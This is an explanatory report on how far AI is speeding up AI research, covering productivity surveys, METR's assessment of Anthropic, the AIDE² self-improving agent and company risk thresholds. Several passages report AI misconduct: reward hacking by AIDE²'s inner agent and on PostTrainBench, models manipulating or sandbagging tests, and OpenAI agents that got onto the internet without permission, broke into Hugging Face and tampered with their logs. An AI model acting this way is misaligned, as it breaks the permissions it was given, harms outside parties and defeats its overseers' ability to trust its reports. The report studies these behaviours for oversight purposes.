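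METR had trouble repeating the experiment with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part in a second study because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably the least willing to give it up, so the study would have underestimated the benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

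METR (2026) then tried to design a better survey, asking 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the value of their work as well as its speed. AI might let a researcher build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but if the display isn't important, the researcher has gained little. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

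Even these answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people answered at least tenfold to two or more of the questions about value, and METR was confident that the two whose work it could look at had exaggerated. The participants came mainly from GitHub, universities and METR's own contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. But researchers at Anthropic, who get new models early and use them heavily, might gain more.

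### Working backward from the code

Kwa estimates the gain without asking anyone how productive they feel. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps them with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, an eightfold increase in code then gives:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This model sets the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work at 1. A different elasticity would barely change the result, though it usually matters a lot for results like this. If coding can't easily replace other work (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers who code faster will spend less of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and the time they saved would raise their total output 2.75-fold. If coding replaces other work easily (an elasticity of 3), they will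 spend almost all their time coding. AI would then need to make each hour only 4.2 times as productive, and total output would rise 3.07-fold.

The eightfold increase in code written by Anthropic's staff also rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If that bottleneck existed, even instant coding would let researchers at most double the time they spend on other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code.

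That step assumes that people write only code that helps their research, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Kwa lists reasons why they might write more than that. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Researchers may also produce code of little value because writing it now takes so little effort, or because working with agents is fun.

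Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 after applying the 1.8-fold correction and allowing for AI speeding up routine code more than important code. If AI also uses twice as many lines as a person would, and half of the remaining code is useless, the real increase in code is twofold and the uplift would fall further, to about 1.4.

Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. Including AI's help with other parts of research would raise the estimate. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the simplest model's estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

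### From researchers to the laboratory

To turn researcher uplift into faster software progress, Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experimental compute)^0.45

With no extra experimental compute, the second term is 1. The estimates above then give these results:

| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Speed of software progress |
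|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | 2.1 |
| Kwa's simplest model | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's survey, highest median | 2 | 1.5 |
| METR's survey, lowest median | 1.4 | 1.2 |

In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. By this formula, a real fourfold uplift would have been enough to double it. This is another reason to think the staff survey was too optimistic, though nobody has measured the formula's exponents well.

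AI speeds up model improvement even less than it speeds up software progress. Suppose half of the yearly improvement in models comes from better software and half from larger training runs, which keep growing at their usual rate. If software improves 1.8 times as fast, models improve only 1.4 times as fast (½ × 1.8 + ½ × 1).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured the end of this chain directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic invited METR to do it while preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and took no payment for the work. AI companies do, however, give METR access to their models.

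The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including data on some models that Anthropic hadn't released.

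METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analyzes the data. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

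This estimate covers tasks with a clear definition of success. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate may not apply to more complex real work. AI is weakest at such work, including open-ended research, so the abilities that matter most for full automation may have improved more slowly.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' results alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. The unreleased models scored too high for that, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But part of the rise could still be a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

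Outsiders can partly examine the benchmark trend, but they have to take METR's judgment on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

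Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The agreement makes a figure near two more believable, although both estimates relied on Anthropic's data.

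### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

Experimental compute might explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. Counting those chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. In Greenblatt's formula, for example, doubling both researcher output and experimental compute makes software progress twice as fast, while doubling researcher output alone makes it only 1.46 times as fast, a little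 less than half of the increase.

A rough calculation supports Tadepalli. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, AI alone would have made models improve 1.8 times as fast. If half of their improvement comes from larger training runs, software would have to improve 2.6 times as fast to achieve that (½ × 2.6 + ½ × 1 = 1.8). With no extra experimental compute, the researcher uplift would then have to be about 5.7, higher than even the staff survey's estimate. Researchers may have gained more from AI since Kwa and Anthropic made their estimates in the first half of the year, but extra chips for experiments would also reduce the uplift needed.

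The extra chips are partly an effect of AI, since they are worth more to a company whose researchers can use them. But the difference between extra chips and AI's help matters for self-sustaining acceleration, because AI can keep helping researchers without new outside inputs, while someone has to manufacture and pay for more chips.

### Experiments without people in the loop

At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still direct the research. Other developers have tried, on a much smaller scale, to remove people from the research entirely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by how involved people remain and what the system improves. Some systems only revise their own answers or generate training data, while others are meant to improve the research process itself.

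AIDE², which Weco AI published in July 2026, belongs to the last group. Its inner AI agent does research tasks, and its outer agent repeatedly rewrites the inner one to make it better at them. The outer agent worked for eight days without human help, in about 100 steps according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026). Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that by the end, the inner agent did better than one that human experts had tuned by hand for two years.

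The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) also reports that the inner agent's rate of reward hacking, or getting a high score without really doing the task, fell from 63 to 34 percent over seven versions. The outer agent judged each version by a measure that the inner agent couldn't see, so cheating didn't help. A self-improving system without such a measure could easily get better at cheating instead of research.

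AIDE² shows that AI can improve a research agent with no human help, and much faster than people did. For recursive self-improvement, the improved agent must also be better at making the next improvement. A higher score on research tasks doesn't establish that, because the outer agent, not the improved one, did the rewriting. If the outer agent stays the same, it is like an engineer improving a product, and progress will probably slow as it runs out of good ideas.

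Researchers could settle the question by putting the seventh version in the outer role, giving it the original inner agent, and seeing whether it got further than the first outer agent did with the same time and computing power. If it did, they could put the best agent it produced in the outer role and repeat the test. Gains that grew with each round would be evidence of a strengthening loop. But AIDE² rewrote only the scaffold around a model, and Ord expects gains from such changes to run out early.

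### A one-time speed-up or a lasting acceleration?

Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up well before AI could do all of a researcher's job. This counts against the strictest version of the trigger view, in which little changes until AI matches people. METR had already criticized Anthropic in May for overlooking the possibility that progress could speed up greatly before full automation. Progress could still jump again once AI matches human researchers.

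A speed-up isn't necessarily self-sustaining, because progress can double in speed once and then stay at the new pace. For example, coding agents might make researchers twice as productive, but later agents might add little because choosing problems and running experiments still take as long as before.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A one-time speed-up would instead leave AI improving at twice the old pace, which is fast but much easier to plan for.

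METR's main estimate can't distinguish between the two. It compares the average pace in two periods, and a self-sustaining acceleration in its first year could produce the same averages as a single speed-up. The difference would show in what happens next. According to dprkay, Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. Suppose that the pace either stays there or doubles every year:

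| Time from now | Points gained at a constant pace | Points gained if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.5 | 17 |
| 1 year | 29 | 42 |
| 2 years | 58 | 126 |

After six months, the two paths are less than three points apart. That gap would be hard to detect, since two models with the same date on METR's chart can differ by more than 1.5 points. After a year, the gap is 13 points, which should be much easier to detect. Anthropic would have to keep publishing scores for its unreleased models, because a delayed release could otherwise look like a slowdown.

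Epoch AI tested whether a straight line or an accelerating curve better predicted later scores on four measures of AI capability, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like that can speed up progress even if AI isn't speeding up AI research, so acceleration alone doesn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

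Combining companies' revenue can also make growth appear to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total. An average of AI progress across laboratories could mislead in the same way, so researchers need separate data on each company.

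They also need to know how much staff and computing power went into the research. If a company's progress sped up while its staff and chips grew at their usual rates, AI would be the likely cause. If computing power for experiments also grew faster, as Tadepalli suspects, the acceleration might end when the company could no longer buy chips so quickly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track both how much of their research AI does and how this affects progress and human oversight.

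The most direct evidence would come from measuring how much each new model adds to research. A company could randomly assign research teams either its newest model or the previous one, give each team the same computing power, and compare their progress after a few months. Fewer people would refuse to take part than in METR's second experiment, because nobody would have to work without AI.

Such a trial could also check Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that productivity rises about 9 percent for each index point, which is below the threshold of about 15 percent. If the new model scored four points higher, teams using it would get about 41 percent more done at the estimated rate (1.09^4) and about 75 percent more at the threshold rate (1.15^4). Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain was growing.

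## Where to draw the line: ability, share of work or speed of progress

A company or government that wants to act before humans lose control of AI research needs a threshold it can check. It could look at what AI can do in tests, how much of a laboratory's research AI does, or how fast AI capabilities improve. Human-level AI research ability is based on the first measure, and the other two can give different results. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before while those models were still far from replacing its researchers.

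### What each measure can detect

An AI system would cross an ability line when it could do whole research projects, from choosing the question to judging the results, as well as a laboratory's own staff could and at a price the laboratory would pay. This line can give early warning, because a company can test a model before putting it to work. But AI's abilities are so uneven that one remaining weakness could keep a model below the line long after the model had taken over most of the research.

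Tests can also misjudge a model. The agents that cheated on PostTrainBench looked better at research than they were. A model could instead do badly on purpose. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability. In the policy's revision history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. A company that wanted to stay below an ability line could leave out such techniques deliberately.

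A share-of-work line is easier to monitor, since companies already record how much code AI writes and how long their agents run. It can also give earlier warning than a speed line, because a company changes how it works before those changes produce better models. But whether a company has crossed the line depends on what it counts. If the line were at 50 percent, Anthropic would be well past it when counting Claude's share of merged code (more than 80 percent), but well short of it when counting the share of research work that Claude does with only high-level supervision (26 percent). A company could also stay below the line by having someone approve every step without checking anything.

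A line based on speed of progress measures the pace that the rest of society has to keep up with. It doesn't require predicting how much chips, experiments or the remaining human tasks will slow research down, because the measured pace already includes their effects. However, it gives a later warning than the other two lines. A new model's scores reflect research that finished months earlier, and it takes several models to establish a trend. Someone then has to work out whether AI caused the speed-up, since a new method or more chips could have the same effect.

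Companies can influence this measure too, by choosing a convenient baseline or withholding the scores of unreleased models. A company has reason to make its progress look slow if it would face restrictions at the line, or fast if it wants to attract investors.

### The thresholds companies have set

The lines that companies choose for themselves can also influence the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of that policy by the research organization GovAI, notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

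The current version of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. For this second route, it must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

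OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain similar thresholds. The table gives the thresholds from the 2025 versions, and later versions may differ because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

| Company and version | What crosses the threshold | Kind of line |
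|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five | Ability |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automation | Speed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Closest to share of work |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | AI is a superhuman research scientist | Ability |
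| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical", alternative) | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed |

All three companies set thresholds for both ability and speed of progress. OpenAI calls its ability test a leading indicator and its speed test a lagging one. None of the companies sets a threshold for the share of work done by AI, although that is the easiest measure for them to track day to day.

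The thresholds are far enough apart that two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If AI doubled the speed of a company's progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. Anthropic's ability threshold is also less strict about cost than human-level AI research ability, which requires AI to cost no more than people. If the cost of running AI keeps falling about 13-fold a year, a system that initially costs five times as much as the staff it could replace would match their cost in about seven and a half months.

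Doubling the overall rate of progress can require software to improve three times as fast. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the combined gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal gains in one year (3 × 3 × 3). By Greenblatt's rough formula, researchers would need to get about 7.4 times as much done to triple the pace of software progress without extra chips for experiments (7.4^0.55 ≈ 3).

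### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. On February 10, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a completely rewritten policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add a threshold that is earlier or easier to measure.

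In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker model it had made, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the report in May and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. The evidence included a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it, which could contribute to the same danger.

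METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument left a gap, as any line based on ability does, because a model that can't replace a laboratory's staff may still help them work much faster.

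The rewritten policy included a threshold for the speed of progress, which would be met if AI compressed two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities, and said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance.

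The two readings would have given different results at the time. In March, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is well above a doubling. But by Greenblatt's formula, that gain would make capabilities improve only about 1.5 times as fast if half of the improvement in models came from larger training runs.

By August, Anthropic was close to the threshold, though it still said publicly that it hadn't reached a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so it treated the threshold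 as an early warning rather than the point where catastrophe becomes likely.

Anthropic's position then changed quickly in the documents it filed to sell shares. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that it had already failed to recognize one until afterward. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it had not based this decision on its observations of current models.

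The day before, Anthropic had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The company had therefore met its threshold for speed of progress while still well short of its threshold for ability.

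The main disadvantage of a speed line is that the warning comes late. Acting on expectations reduces this problem but makes the decision much harder to check. Anthropic had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of the published assessment, and the filing doesn't specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. If Anthropic published even a rough forecast with dates, outsiders could later compare it with what happened.

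Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to pause development. In its original 2023 policy, it committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy is less demanding. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behavior and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

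### Is parity a natural boundary of danger?

The best argument for drawing the line at parity with human researchers is that people could lose oversight beyond it. While people do part of the research, they can see how each new model was made and have some chance of noticing a fault. Once AI can do all of it, a company can take people out of the process, and competition gives it a strong reason to. Chan and colleagues warn that people could then lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend could "poison" the development of their successors.

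People would also have less reason to trust the evidence that a model was safe. Anthropic expects that, at its threshold, AI might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and might be good at concealing or manipulating evidence.

Faster progress would be more dangerous because some threats would speed up more than the defenses against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help people design both more quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Faster progress could also turn a country's modest lead in military research into a decisive one. AI might speed up safety research as well, which would offset some of these dangers.

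But both changes can begin well before parity. Anthropic's research has already sped up, and its staff supervise a growing share of Claude's work only at a high level. Parity also doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate further, since diminishing returns or a shortage of chips could still slow fully automated research.

Some serious harms don't depend on research ability. AI could become superhuman at hacking, for example, long before it becomes superhuman at everything else. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests that each agent was supposed to complete alone. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.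 OpenAI had not replaced its researchers with these agents, and the agents didn't need to be capable of replacing them to break into another company.

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for dangers like these, and at least two of them don't require a model to be good at AI research. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The other applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive.

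Automated AI research could still make all the other dangers arrive sooner, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for having a threshold for it. That is a good reason to watch how fast capabilities are improving, but it doesn't justify drawing the line at parity with human researchers.

Parity with human researchers is more useful as a deadline for deciding how people will oversee research they no longer need to do. Companies could track how close they are by recording the share of research decisions that a person really checks. An ability test can't measure this share, because a company may stop checking an AI system's work while the system is still worse than its staff, or keep checking it after the system becomes better.

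### What researchers think of red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The concern that it would amplify every other risk came up in 18 interviews, and the concern that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17.

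The interviewers defined automation broadly, as AI that contributes meaningfully to developing frontier models, so these answers don't show that the researchers regarded parity as the dangerous moment. One researcher at a leading company objected to treating self-improvement as something that isn't happening now but will suddenly start working one day, and expected a much more gradual change. Another did expect a threshold, but at the point where a model can evaluate its own answers, because human time would then no longer limit progress.

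The researchers disagreed about red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw problems with them. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Some participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance without extreme surveillance. Others worried that a line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be of use.

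A former researcher at a frontier company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Anthropic's speed threshold is more flexible but less trustworthy, because the company can consider forecasts and the reasons progress sped up, and outsiders have to rely on its judgment. A fixed limit on a public measure would be easier to enforce but more likely to miss the real danger.

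Almost all the researchers favored some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds, often without being asked to compare the two. The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also predate the rapid growth in automated research during 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

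Transparency would be necessary even with a red line. Among the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. If companies keep these models internal, outsiders won't be able to tell when one has crossed a line. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies should measure. They suggest standard reports on how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is progressing, which would help outsiders check a share-of-work line or a speed line. For an ability line, they suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a new model internally.
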